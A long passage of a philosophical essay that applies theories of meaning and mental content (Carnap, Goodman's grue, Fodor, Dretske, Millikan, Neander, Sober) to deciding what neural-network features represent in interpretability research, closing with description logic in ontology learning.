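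His example, on page 38, is the word "Pferd", which one linguist translates as "horse" and the other as "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, nothing Karl says about actual things can favour either translation. So the linguist asks about a possible animal, one like a horse but with a single horn in the middle of its forehead. He can describe it in German, point to a real horse and describe the change, or show Karl a picture. If Karl would call the animal a "Pferd", that supports "horse or unicorn"; otherwise, it supports "horse". Karl can answer without believing in unicorns, just as people can discuss a dream or a fairy tale without believing its events happened. Carnap wants the linguist to ask even about cases that the laws of nature rule out.

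A further example against extensionalism is a dictionary that reverses the usual entries, translating "Einhorn" as "goblin" and "Kobold" as "unicorn". All four words have an empty extension, so an extensionalist must hold that no fact about how Germans speak counts against the new dictionary. Carnap doubts that any linguist would accept it, and his doubt seems right.

The method does not always give a clear answer. Karl has little trouble telling whether "Mensch" (human being) applies to animals now alive, but he may not know whether it applies to a creature halfway between a man and a hawk, because he has never needed to decide. Carnap calls this intensional vagueness and concludes, on page 40, that Karl does not completely understand his own word. A sceptic can also object that the linguist's questions contain words such as "horn" and "forehead", which have rival translations too. Carnap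 has the investigator start by pointing at objects and then use only words already interpreted, which limits the problem but does not quite remove it.

### From a robot to a network

Carnap defines the intension of a word for a speaker as the general condition a thing must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. This makes intension a disposition, like a car's ability to accelerate at a certain rate. Carnap says we can find out whether a car has that ability by driving it, or by studying the engine and calculating what it would do (pp. 42–43). With people, only the first method, observing behaviour, was practical in 1955, because nobody could predict a speaker's answers from his nervous system, and this is still true today. Carnap therefore turns to a robot whose blueprint the investigator has.

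The robot has three inputs. Input A is an eye, B takes a description of a kind of object, and C takes a word. The robot receives a word through C and an object or description through A or B, then answers yes or no to whether the word applies, or abstains. From the blueprint and the laws of physics, the investigator may be able to calculate that the robot answers yes for a given word exactly when the object has some property $F_1$, and no exactly when it has some property $F_2$. The boundary of the word's intension then lies somewhere between $F_1$ and $F_2$.

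The investigator can calculate what the robot would say if it saw a unicorn, even though there are no unicorns. But the calculation fails for some physically impossible objects. Suppose it uses the law that iron is solid at 60°F, perhaps to establish that the robot's cogwheels do not melt. The premise that the robot is looking at liquid iron at 60°F contradicts this law, so any conclusion follows. Input B avoids this problem because a card that mentions liquid iron is an ordinary card. Carnap considers studying structure more powerful than studying behaviour, because it can give a general answer and, in favourable circumstances, a complete one.

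A researcher who studies a neural network is in some ways better placed than Carnap's investigator, because the weights are a full blueprint that determines the feature's activation on any input. But running the network on a text gives only one response, like asking Karl one question. Researchers can rarely derive from millions of weights a general rule of the form "the feature fires if and only if the text has property F" in terms that people understand. They can in simple cases, such as when a feature depends only on the current token. A researcher can then compute its activation for all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and list every token that makes it fire.

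The comparison is weaker for behaviour. Carnap's robot answers a question about whether a word applies, whereas a feature takes a value. A language model also receives only text, so a description of a unicorn is the same kind of input as any other. If a feature labelled "horses" fires on "a thing like a horse with one horn", it may be responding to the word "horse", so a careful researcher would describe the animal without that word.

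Karl, the German speaker in Carnap's example, can decline to say whether a man-hawk is a "Mensch", but a network computes a value for a feature on any input, even nonsense unlike anything in its training. That value is a fact about the network, but it may be poor evidence of what the feature detects in ordinary text. Carnap handles vagueness by giving a word two conditions, one for when it applies and one for when it doesn't, with a gap between them. An explanation could similarly state where the feature fires strongly and where it stays at zero, and leave the strange cases in between undecided.

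### Possible inputs that anyone can type

Carnap needed descriptions and blueprints because the linguist could not produce a unicorn. For a language model, the merely possible cases are texts that nobody has written yet. If the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens and the longest input the model accepts has $L$ tokens, the number of possible inputs is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L}|V|^{k},$$

which is finite, and a researcher can type any one of them. An animal with a heart and no kidneys may never have lived, but a sentence about one takes a few seconds to write.

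This largely answers Quine's objection, at least for labels that concern the text alone. "Possible input" here means a list of at most $L$ tokens, so the definition does not depend on "necessarily" or on any notion of meaning. If two labels disagree about even one such list, the researcher's choice between them can be right or wrong, depending on how the feature responds to that list. *Semantics*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, describes how he reconstructed intensions as functions that give an extension for each possible state of the world. Whether the label "contains the name of a weekday" applies to a text depends only on the text, so its function gives the same set of texts in every state of the world. A complete list of those texts would therefore capture the label's whole intension. The label's wording is still somewhat vague, since raters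 may disagree about whether "Mnday" counts.

No researcher could complete such a list, because there are far too many texts of even 32 tokens to run through the network. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) compares the gap between feasible and infeasible computations to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Researchers therefore have to think of a case before they can test it, just as Carnap's linguist had to suspect that "Pferd" might cover unicorns before he could ask about them.

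Labels such as "true statements" are an exception to this because they depend on facts outside the input. Let $f(x)$ be the feature's activation on text $x$, and let $E(x,w)$ be whether the label applies to $x$ when the world is in state $w$. The activation depends on $w$ only through $x$. In 1951, Quine could use "9" and "the number of planets" as two names for the same thing, but they stopped naming the same thing when astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006. "The Sun has nine planets" went from true to false, yet a fixed network would give the same activation to that string before and after the change.

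So the label "true statements" cannot exactly describe any feature in every state of the world. It might describe a feature quite well in the actual world, but so might "statements that people generally accept" or "statements that the training text usually asserts". A researcher can distinguish some of these labels by testing the feature on popular misconceptions and obscure truths, as long as whoever judges whether the label applies looks up the facts instead of relying on general knowledge. The label "the model is deceiving someone" raises a similar problem because whether a statement is deceptive depends partly on what the model takes to be true, which may not be clear from the text. Philosophers who think that an internal state represents whatever caused it, or whatever it has the function of detecting, would also consider facts about the network's training.

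### Differences that no input can show

The heart and kidney phrases apply to the same things by accident. Guigon contrasts them with "triangular" (having three angles) and "trilateral" (having three sides), which apply to the same figures in every possible case, so Carnap's test cannot tell them apart. Philosophers call a distinction hyperintensional if it separates contents that are necessarily equivalent.

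The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hyperintensionality, revised in January 2026, collects many apparent examples. A 40% chance of success is necessarily a 60% chance of failure, but people are more inclined to expect a good outcome when they hear the first description. "2 + 2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" are both true in every possible world, though only one is about triangles. If the meaning of a sentence were the set of worlds in which it is true, the two would mean the same thing. Explanation also seems to be hyperintensional, because one mathematical truth can explain another without being explained by it, even though both are necessary.

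The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that intuitions like these mislead us. "Vera is a vixen because Vera is a female fox" sounds right and the reverse sounds wrong, but if "vixen" and "female fox" are synonyms, the two sentences express the same proposition. He thinks we judge a "because" sentence by asking whether it would be a good answer to a "why" question, and that good answers use the more familiar term. In his view, a theory that adds distinctions to accommodate such judgements is overfitting bad data. His critics, some of whom cite experiments, reply that he has the psychology wrong, and the dispute is unresolved.

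Experiments can give evidence, independent of anyone's intuitions about "because", of whether a neural network detects equilateral triangles by their sides or by their angles. A researcher can look for the part of the network that makes the comparison and show it other shapes, such as a rhombus, which has equal sides and usually unequal angles, or an oblong, which has equal angles and unequal sides. This test fits a criterion that Guigon takes from David Armstrong, for whom distinct properties must give things distinct causal powers. Equal sides and equal angles have distinct causal powers within the network if some part of it reacts to one and not to the other.

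Real detectors also work with approximate equality, and at a given tolerance a triangle can have roughly equal sides without having roughly equal angles. In a triangle with angles of 59, 60 and 61 degrees, the largest angle is 3.4% bigger than the smallest, but by the sine rule the longest side is only 2.0% longer than the shortest. A detector with a tolerance of 3% would accept this triangle if it compared sides and reject it if it compared angles. "Roughly equal sides" and "roughly equal angles" are therefore ordinary rival explanations that some inputs can distinguish, although producing such an input may take a very precise drawing.

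### Goodman's "grue"

Nelson Goodman found a problem for rival hypotheses that disagree about many cases, none of which anyone has examined yet. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, gives the standard version. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before some future time $t_0$, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before $t_0$. No object has to change colour to be grue. All the emeralds that anyone has examined are green, and since people examined them before $t_0$, they are also grue. The observations therefore fit "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first statement implies that any emeralds nobody observes before $t_0$ are green, while the second implies that they are blue.

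Everyone expects the next emerald to be green. Goodman accepts David Hume's argument that nothing guarantees the future will resemble the past, and asks instead why we treat "green" as a legitimate basis for prediction but not "grue". He calls predicates like "green" projectible. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, points out that this only names the solution until someone can say what makes a predicate projectible.

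Anyone can build a grue-like label for a feature. Take a probing dataset $D$, a label $E$ that fits it, and any other label $E'$, and define

$$G(x)=\begin{cases}E(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in } D\\ E'(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$G$ has the same concept vector as $E$ on $D$, whatever $D$ contains. The table shows the result when $E$ is "mentions a weekday" and $E'$ is "mentions a month".

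| Text | In the probing dataset? | "Mentions a weekday" | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "See you on Friday" | yes | applies | applies |
| "It rained all April" | yes | does not apply | does not apply |
| "Closed on Tuesday" | no | applies | does not apply |
| "She left in June" | no | does not apply | applies |

A researcher doesn't have to wait until $t_0$, as people with emeralds do. Running "She left in June" through the network would probably refute $G$ immediately. But applying the same recipe to the enlarged dataset gives a new rival. If there are $N$ possible inputs and a researcher has tested $n$ of them, there are $2^{N-n}$ ways to sort all the inputs into yes and no that agree with the results so far. Each new test halves that number, which reaches one only when the researcher has tested every input. Researchers must ignore nearly all of these rivals, and they need a reason for choosing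 which ones to take seriously.

### Simplicity

The obvious reason is that "green" is simpler, since the definition of "grue" mentions a time and two colours. Goodman's answer begins with a companion predicate, "bleen", which applies to things that are blue and observed before $t_0$ or green and not observed before $t_0$. Write $O$ for "observed before $t_0$". Then

$$\text{grue} = (O \text{ and green}) \text{ or } (\text{not } O \text{ and blue})$$

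$$\text{green} = (O \text{ and grue}) \text{ or } (\text{not } O \text{ and bleen})$$

Simplicity depends on the vocabulary a person starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", so "green" would be the complicated predicate for them. Scorzato extends the point to whole theories. Anyone can define a new symbol $\Xi$ to stand for everything a theory asserts and write the theory as $\Xi = 0$, which looks as simple as a theory could be.

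Whether "days of the week" or "capitalised words ending in -day" is the simpler label also depends on the vocabulary used to express it. A program that reads letters can check the spelling label by looking at the first letter and the last three, but it needs seven complete names for the weekday label. In a vocabulary of tokens, where common words are single units, the weekday label is simpler because it is a list of about seven entries, while the spelling label needs a separate entry for "Faraday", "Holiday", "Birthday" and every other such word. When a program searches for explanations and penalises long ones, whoever decides which terms it may use therefore influences which explanations it favours.

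Scorzato proposes fixing this by requiring each theory to list the quantities it treats as directly measurable. A quantity qualifies only if measuring it gives a central value with an unbroken range of error around it, and Scorzato argues that $\Xi$ will not generally meet this condition. One then compares theories in their shortest forms that keep the same measurements at the same precision. The proposal is recent, and Scorzato acknowledges that the problem has had no widely accepted solution in 70 years.

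Researchers who applied it to features would at least have to state their vocabulary. Tokens are a better candidate than letters, because a language model receives tokens. But deeper layers work with what earlier layers have computed, so the appropriate vocabulary may change from layer to layer. Even with an appropriate vocabulary, a preference for short labels would be justified only if training tends to produce features that are simple in that vocabulary, which researchers would have to test.

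### Entrenchment

Goodman's own solution was that when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we should project the one with the better-entrenched predicates. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have long used "green" in successful predictions and have never used "grue". *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this solution is also inadequate. Buckner notes the more general worry that our entrenched predicates could be a historical accident. Quine later offered some reassurance from evolution. Creatures that noticed useful similarities, such as the colour of edible plants, were more likely to survive, so the categories that seem natural to us have at least been useful in practice.

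That reassurance applies to categories that people use, but a network may use others. Buckner discusses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network misclassify them, often by changes too small for people to see. In one set of experiments, networks trained only on adversarial images classified new, unaltered images well. Networks trained on images without the patterns that people cannot recognise were harder to fool but less accurate. These patterns apparently carry real information about the images, although no human language has an entrenched word for them. Buckner cautions that some of them may be artefacts of deep learning, comparable to lens flare in a photograph.

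Choosing labels by entrenchment favours whatever a human reader finds natural. This is a sensible place to start for language models, since people wrote most of the training text and their categories shape it. But it can give the wrong answer. A participant in *DECODE* found a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta" but not on "state", and a researcher who considered only entrenched predicates would never have described it correctly.

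### Natural properties

David Lewis looked for the difference between "green" and "grue" in the world instead of in our habits. His *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) treats a property as a class of possible things. Any set of actual and possible objects, however arbitrary, therefore has a corresponding property, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains. Being grue is a property, just as being green is. Lewis therefore singles out a small minority of properties as natural. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones that matter to what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees, and green is more natural than grue.

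Naturalness could give a reason to choose between descriptions that agree in every possible case, which neither simplicity nor entrenchment clearly does. The entry on hyperintensionality compares being an electron with being this electron or that one or the next, through all possible electrons. If electrons are essentially electrons, the two properties apply to exactly the same things, but only being an electron is perfectly natural.

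Lewis's standard is hard to apply to text, though. "Day of the week" and "capitalised word ending in -day" are both so far removed from properties like being an electron that it is unclear how to rank them by naturalness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, some philosophers reject the whole idea of naturalness as a mistaken projection of human concerns onto the world.

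For features, one could apply Lewis's two marks of naturalness to the network. A property would be natural for a given network to the extent that inputs sharing it produce similar activations and have similar effects on what the network does next. Researchers can measure both, and the result depends less on their own interests. But the measurements may favour a description that Lewis would call unnatural. Suppose a feature in an early layer fires on exactly seven tokens, the English names of the days. "Names of the days" is a more natural description than a list of the seven tokens. But if the network's weights simply store a separate value for each token, the list better explains how the feature works.

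## What makes an internal state stand for one property and not another

Carnap's linguist could ask Karl whether a horse with a horn was a "Pferd". We can't question a cell in an animal's eye or a feature in a neural network, and no community of speakers has agreed on what it means. If such a state stands for one property and not another, the reason must be what causes it, what it causes, or how it came to exist. Philosophers call what a state represents its content, and for about fifty years they have looked for a theory of content that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

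### The frog and the disjunction problem

Philosophers' favourite example is a frog. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes how a leopard frog throws out its tongue when something small, dark and moving passes at the right distance and speed. The frog cannot tell a fly from a bee or a pellet, but where frogs evolved, enough of these things were flies for the habit to help frogs survive. (Real frogs eat other prey too, but philosophers ignore this for simplicity.) When the frog's visual cells respond, do they represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing? All three descriptions fit about equally well in the frog's usual surroundings, but they imply different things about when the frog makes a mistake. A frog that snaps at an inedible pellet has misperceived it if the state represents flies or food, but has seen it correctly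 and was just unlucky if the state represents small dark moving things.

On the simplest theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls the crude causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. If things of kinds $C_1,\dots,C_k$ can each cause a state $R$, then

$$\text{content}(R) = C_1 \text{ or } C_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } C_k$$

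Suppose an observer mistakes a fox in poor light for a dog, so that the fox causes $R$, the state that dogs usually cause. If $R$ stands for whatever causes it, its content is "dog or fox" and the observer is right. Every new mistake adds another cause to the content, so $R$ can never be wrong. Jerry Fodor made this objection famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. To solve it, a theory must explain why dogs count and foxes don't, without assuming that $R$ means "dog". It must also exclude some causes that involve no error, such as the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?", which can make someone think of dogs, and the image that a dog casts on the retina.

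The same problem arises when a feature labelled "days of the week" fires on "Faraday". The label may be wrong, or it may be right and the feature has misfired. Scores computed from examples always count the mismatch against the label, so "days of the week, or Faraday" would score higher. If features can misfire, the description with the best score is not always the one that correctly says what the feature represents.

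### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution is that some causes depend on others. A state $R$ represents things of kind $C$ if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that $C$s cause $R$.
2. Anything else that causes $R$ does so only because $C$s do, and the reverse is not true.
3. This dependence holds at a given moment, whatever the order in which the causes acquired their power.

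Foxes cause the dog state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but dogs could still cause it if foxes did not. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dog, which salivated at a bell only because it had first salivated at food, even though salivating is not a thought about food.

For the frog, the theory seems to favour "small dark moving thing". If flies turned white, they would no longer set off the response, but other small dark things would. If the frog stopped responding to small dark things, it would also stop responding to flies. But small dark things cause the response only through an image on the retina, so by the same reasoning the frog may represent its own retinal images, an objection Fodor himself discussed. One might reply that animals usually recognise a thing by many different sights and sounds, so no single image is fundamental.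 The theory then gives the state no content at all, because no cause is left on which all the others depend. If the state is normally caused by dogs, for example, dogs can still cause it after any one image stops doing so, and each image can still cause it after dogs change their appearance.

The theory also has trouble with kinds that are hard to tell apart. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people once could not distinguish them and called both "jade". Any change that stopped jadeite from causing a person's "jade" state would have stopped nephrite too, and vice versa. Because the dependence runs both ways, the theory implies that the state represents neither mineral. "Days of the week" and "capitalised words ending in -day" are easier for the theory, because a network could lose its response to one and keep its response to the other.

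### Content from function

Other philosophers begin with biological function. On the usual view, the function of a heart is to pump blood because natural selection favoured past hearts for doing so. A diseased heart still has this function, although it performs it badly. If a state has the function of carrying information about something, it can fail in the same way, and the failure is a misrepresentation.

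Fred Dretske developed this idea with a strict notion of information. $R$ indicates $C$ if, given certain background conditions, $P(C \mid R)=1$. A doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring it, but would stop doing so if squirrels learned to ring it too. $R$ represents $C$ if evolution or learning recruited $R$ because it indicated $C$. If conditions later change, $R$ can occur without $C$ and so represent $C in error.

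Dretske saw a difficulty in deciding what the tiny magnets inside certain ocean bacteria represent. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, which is harmful to them. A bar magnet held above the bacteria can lead them up to their deaths. In that case, the magnets have misrepresented something if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The two go together in the bacteria's normal surroundings, so if the magnets are in a state $R$ for which $P(\text{low oxygen} \mid R)=1$, then $P(\text{magnetic north} \mid R)=1$ too. Dretske replied that a state has a definite content only in a creature that can learn new ways to detect the same thing, because then no fixed list of signals is an equally good candidate for what the state represents. Barry Loewer objected that learning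 stops at death, so each creature's list is finite. Dretske's reply would also rule out innate perception, and he later stopped requiring learning for a state to have content.

Ruth Millikan looks instead at the systems that use a state, which she calls its consumers. On her account, a state represents the condition that had to hold for its use to help ancestral consumers do their job. The frog's prey-catching system fed it only when there was food where it snapped, so the state that system uses represents food. For Millikan, the correlation between the state and food only had to hold often enough to be useful.

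Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with a story about the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a state $B$ that red things cause. The mutants enjoy $B$, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, $B$ represents the absence of snorf, yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and argues that a state can represent a property other than the one that causes it. Otherwise, she says, a tortoise could not recognise food as food, because nutritional value is invisible. Her point about tortoises is fair, but "red" is still the better explanation for predicting when $B$ will occur.

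On Karen Neander's theory, a perceptual state represents what natural selection favoured the sensory system for responding to. Selection cannot favour a sensitivity that a system never had. The frog's eye does not respond to nutrition and the kimu's does not respond to snorfs, so the frog's state represents small, dark, moving things and the kimu's represents red. A further rule excludes the retinal image. The frog responds to the image as a means of responding to the object, not the reverse, so its state represents the object.

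An obvious objection is that, on this theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no mistake, although the theory was supposed to explain mistakes. Neander can reply that the theory still explains other mistakes, as when a frog with damage to its thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs. A greater limitation is that the theory covers only perception. It doesn't explain thoughts about the future, for example, because future events don't cause them.

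| Theory | What fixes the content | What the frog's state represents | Is snapping at a pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | everything that causes the state | flies, pellets and whatever else causes it | no |
| Fodor | the cause on which the others depend | small dark moving things, or their retinal image | no |
| Dretske | what the state has the function of indicating | unclear | unclear |
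| Millikan | the condition for successful use | food | yes |
| Neander | what the system has the function of responding to | small dark moving things | no |

### Selection of and selection for

Fodor thought that natural selection could not solve the problem. If the flies in a frog's habitat were exactly the small dark moving things, then snapping at small dark moving things helped the frog just as much as snapping at flies. On his view, selection can't distinguish between properties that apply to exactly the same things, just as a score computed from examples can't.

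The standard reply relies on the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* a trait. There is selection of a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it. There is selection for a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better (Sober 2008, *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*). Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, and there was selection of both traits but selection for pumping only.

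Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, illustrates this with a child's toy. Disks with holes divide the toy into levels, and the holes get smaller towards the bottom. The toy contains large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. When someone shakes it, only the green balls reach the bottom. There has been selection of green balls and of small balls, but selection only for being small. Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that one could equally say the toy sorts by colour. But a large green ball would stay at the top, which would show that the toy doesn't sort by colour. The holes determine this even if the toy contains no such ball. Fodor had accepted much the same point about a similar toy in an earlier paper, writing that the mechanism's structure determines which other marbles would get through.

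Sober adds that biologists can do something similar with two genes that always occur together, by disabling each in turn and measuring the effect on survival. Such experiments separate a cause from something that only accompanies it. They are less useful for the frog, because both main candidates were causes. Frogs caught food by detecting small dark moving things, and they survived because those things were food.

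Defenders of function-based accounts have tried to choose between the candidate properties by asking what would have evolved if those properties had not occurred together. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to detect red triangles, so perhaps their state represents flies. Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths took this reasoning to an absurd conclusion. If flies had not improved frogs' fitness, frogs would have evolved to detect whatever did, so the state must represent "fitness-enhancing thing", and so must every other state that evolved. Artiga argues that both sides misapply Sober's distinction. Goode and Griffiths's warning is still useful for neural networks, where a similar argument would label every feature "whatever reduces the training error".

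### A machine that detects angles

A closed figure with straight sides that has three angles also has three sides. In 1982, Sober described a machine that nonetheless seems to detect only one of these properties. It passes pieces of wire through two detectors in series. The first lets through only closed figures with straight sides, and the second lets through straight-sided wire only if it has three angles. The machine therefore outputs only triangles, as it would if the second detector counted sides instead. The difference shows up when someone feeds wires directly into the second detector, because an open wire with three angles has four sides.

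| Wire | Sides | Angles | Angle detector | A side detector in its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| triangle | 3 | 3 | passes | passes |
| square | 4 | 4 | blocks | blocks |
| open chain of four segments | 4 | 3 | passes | blocks |
| open chain of three segments | 3 | 2 | blocks | passes |

Sober concluded that the machine outputs a wire because the wire is triangular (has three angles), not because it is trilateral (has three sides). If the two properties differ in what they cause, they are different properties.

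*The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory* (Marshall, 2022) disputes this. Once the wire is in the second detector, only its having three angles matters. Being triangular also requires being closed and straight-sided, so it includes more than the cause. When the wire enters the machine, the fact that it is a closed straight-sided figure and the fact that it has three angles jointly cause the output. Sober needs to combine these into the single fact that the wire is triangular, but anyone who thinks triangularity and trilaterality are the same property will say that this is also the fact that the wire is trilateral. Asking what would have happened otherwise does not help either, because the machine would not have output the wire if it had not been triangular, or if it had not been trilateral.

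Marshall may well be right about properties, but he also says that both sides should deny that the wire's being a closed straight-sided figure and its having three sides jointly caused the output. That implies that one part of the machine responds to angles and none responds to the number of sides, which is enough for someone who wants to know how the machine works. Philosophers can agree about what each detector does even if they disagree about whether there are two properties.

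### What training selects for

Training a network resembles natural selection in that it favours whatever reduces the loss, a measure of the network's error on the training data. Suppose two properties always occur together in those data. A network that relies on the first property and a network that relies on the second can then give the same outputs on every training input, in which case they have the same loss, and the loss alone cannot favour either one. But training adjusts the weights of one particular network, and the adjustments depend on what that network already computes.

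A small example shows how. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if a word names a weekday and 0 otherwise, and let $G(x)$ be 1 if it is a capitalised word ending in "-day" and 0 otherwise. Earlier layers compute both, and a feature adds them with weights that training can change:

$$a(x) = w_F F(x) + w_G G(x)$$

If the training data contain neither "Faraday" nor "lundi", nor any other word that separates the two, then $F(x_i)=G(x_i)$ for every training input $x_i$. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss $L$ with respect to that weight, and here the slopes are equal:

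$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_F}=\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial a(x_i)}F(x_i)=\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial a(x_i)}G(x_i)=\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_G}$$

Every training step changes the two weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Suppose the loss is lowest when they add up to 1. If both start at zero, both end at 0.5. If $w_F$ starts at 0.4 and $w_G$ at zero, they end at 0.7 and 0.3, and the feature will respond to "lundi" with 0.7 and to "Faraday" with 0.3. In Sober's sense, training has selected for both properties, because the response to each helped reduce the error. Neither "days of the week" nor "capitalised words ending in -day" fully describes what the feature responds to.

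If the earlier layers had computed only $G$, training could have selected only for the spelling, for the same reason that evolution could not select frogs' eyes for responding to nutrition. So training can select for one of two properties that always occurred together in training, but which one depends on the network's starting weights and on what its earlier layers compute. Real networks are more complicated because their earlier layers also change during training.

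Fodor raised a different problem for theories that say learning fixes content. A student learns to recognise dogs under a teacher's supervision and meets a fox for the first time just after the lessons end. The fox causes the same internal state that dogs do, which looks like a mistake. But a fox would also have caused that state just before the lessons ended, so perhaps the student had learned to recognise "dog or fox". Replying that the teacher meant dogs doesn't help, because the theory was supposed to explain content without relying on anyone's intentions.

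Another possible reply is that the teacher would have corrected the student. The equivalent claim about a network is that further training would correct the feature. A researcher can test this by adding texts about Faraday to the training data and checking whether the feature stops firing on them. But the test shows what the feature would respond to after more training, which may differ from what it responds to now.

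### Vehicles and contents in neural networks

Philosophers who write about interpretability have adopted several of these ideas. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that researchers use the word "feature" in two ways. In an influential 2020 paper on image networks, Chris Olah and colleagues describe features both as parts of a network connected by weights and as things that neurons detect, such as dog heads. The essay recommends separating the vehicle, the internal state that represents something, from the content, which is what it represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. A neuron or a sparse autoencoder unit is a vehicle, and rival explanations are competing claims about its content. A better sparse autoencoder may find better vehicles without settling what they represent.

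*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes content as the external condition that matters to the task and makes sense of how the network's internal states interact. This resembles Millikan's view, because content depends on how the network uses a state as well as on what causes it. Suppose a feature fires on the names of weekdays, and later layers use it to predict which day comes next. "Days of the week" helps explain why the prediction succeeds, while the ending "-day" doesn't. If later layers use the feature to find rhymes for "pay", the ending is the better explanation. But a network might use one feature for both tasks, in which case the approach may assign it two contents. The approach also faces the problem of the kimu, since a network may succeed because of a condition that the feature cannot detect.

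Looking at how a model uses an internal state rules out some hasty conclusions about what the state stands for. Several teams have trained simple classifiers to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that the internal state a classifier detects should not count as a belief unless the model also uses it to guide its behaviour in a suitable way. Researchers can test for such use by changing the state and observing how the model behaves.

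Philosophers disagree about whether information is the right starting point. Williams and colleagues mention a rival family of theories on which a set of internal states represents a set of things because the relations among the states mirror those among the things. The finding that two language models represent the days of the week in a circle fits this view. The days follow one another in a cycle, but capitalised words ending in "-day" have no such order, so the circle counts in favour of "days of the week". Structure alone is not enough, because the seven notes of a musical scale also form a cycle. Only a link to actual weekdays could show that the circle represents days and not notes. The circle is also evidence about a group of states, so it is weaker evidence about what any single feature represents.

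Philosophers also dispute whether content depends on history. Donald Davidson imagined a chance collision of particles that produces Swampman, an exact physical copy of Davidson. Swampman has no evolutionary or personal past, so on theories like Millikan's and Neander's his states have no functions and no content. Many people find this hard to believe. Defenders reply that we cannot learn what content is in real creatures from intuitions about such a strange case, just as a liquid that everyone mistakes for water need not be water. For networks, the theories would imply that if a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained network, only the trained one would represent anything, even though the two would respond identically to every input and every intervention. Someone predicting a network's behavior can therefore use its training history as evidence about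 its weights without deciding whether that history is part of the content.

Philosophers also disagree about whether there is always one correct content. Daniel Dennett and David Papineau think it is acceptable to say that it is indeterminate whether the frog represents flies or food, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory must still give more determinate contents for human thoughts. Rosenberg (2013) accepts indeterminacy for mental states in general. In the discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan comments that neither informational theories nor theories based on function pick out contents as precise as the ones we take mental states to have. Williams and colleagues make a related point about vehicles. They doubt that a network has a single true division into parts, and would judge a division by how well it helps researchers understand, predict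 and change what the network does. If the same holds for content, "food" might be the right description for explaining why frogs survive, and "small dark moving thing" for predicting when they snap. "Fly" would still predict their snapping incorrectly, because they also snap at pellets.

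## How ontology learning defines and scores a description

Researchers in ontology learning, a branch of AI that builds and extends ontologies from data, write both their descriptions and the background knowledge in a logical language. A program can then check whether two descriptions that agree on every tested example must agree on all others. English labels such as "kitchen" don't allow this check because they come without written rules. Two people can agree that a photograph shows a kitchen but disagree about whether every kitchen has a stove, so they cannot work out whether "kitchen" and "room containing a stove" must always apply together.

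### A language for descriptions

Ontologies are usually written in a description logic, a formal language with three kinds of names, as *An Introduction to Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Applied to Multimedia* (2019) explains. Individuals are particular things, such as a room $r_1$ or a stove $s_1$. Classes, often called concepts, are kinds of thing, such as Room, Kitchen and Stove. Roles are relations between two individuals, such as "contains". A knowledge base $\mathcal{K}$ has two parts. The ABox holds facts about individuals, such as $\text{Kitchen}(r_1)$ and $\text{contains}(r_1,s_1)$. The TBox holds general rules, or axioms, such as $\text{Kitchen}\sqsubseteq\text{Room}$, which means every kitchen is a room.

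Operators combine these names into class expressions. The widely used description logic $\mathcal{ALC}$ has five:

| Operator | Example | Reading in English |
|---|---|---|
| and | $\text{Kitchen}\sqcap\text{Large}$ | is a kitchen and is large |
| or | $\text{Kitchen}\sqcup\text{Bathroom}$ | is a kitchen or a bathroom |
| not | $\neg\text{Kitchen}$ | is not a kitchen |
| some | $\exists\text{contains}.\text{Stove}$ | contains at least one stove |
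| only | $\forall\text{contains}.\text{Stove}$ | contains nothing except stoves |

Two of these may not mean what an English speaker expects. "Not a kitchen" applies to spoons and planets as well as to bedrooms, so "a room other than a kitchen" has to be written as $\text{Room}\sqcap\neg\text{Kitchen}$. An empty room satisfies "contains only stoves", because it contains nothing that isn't a stove.

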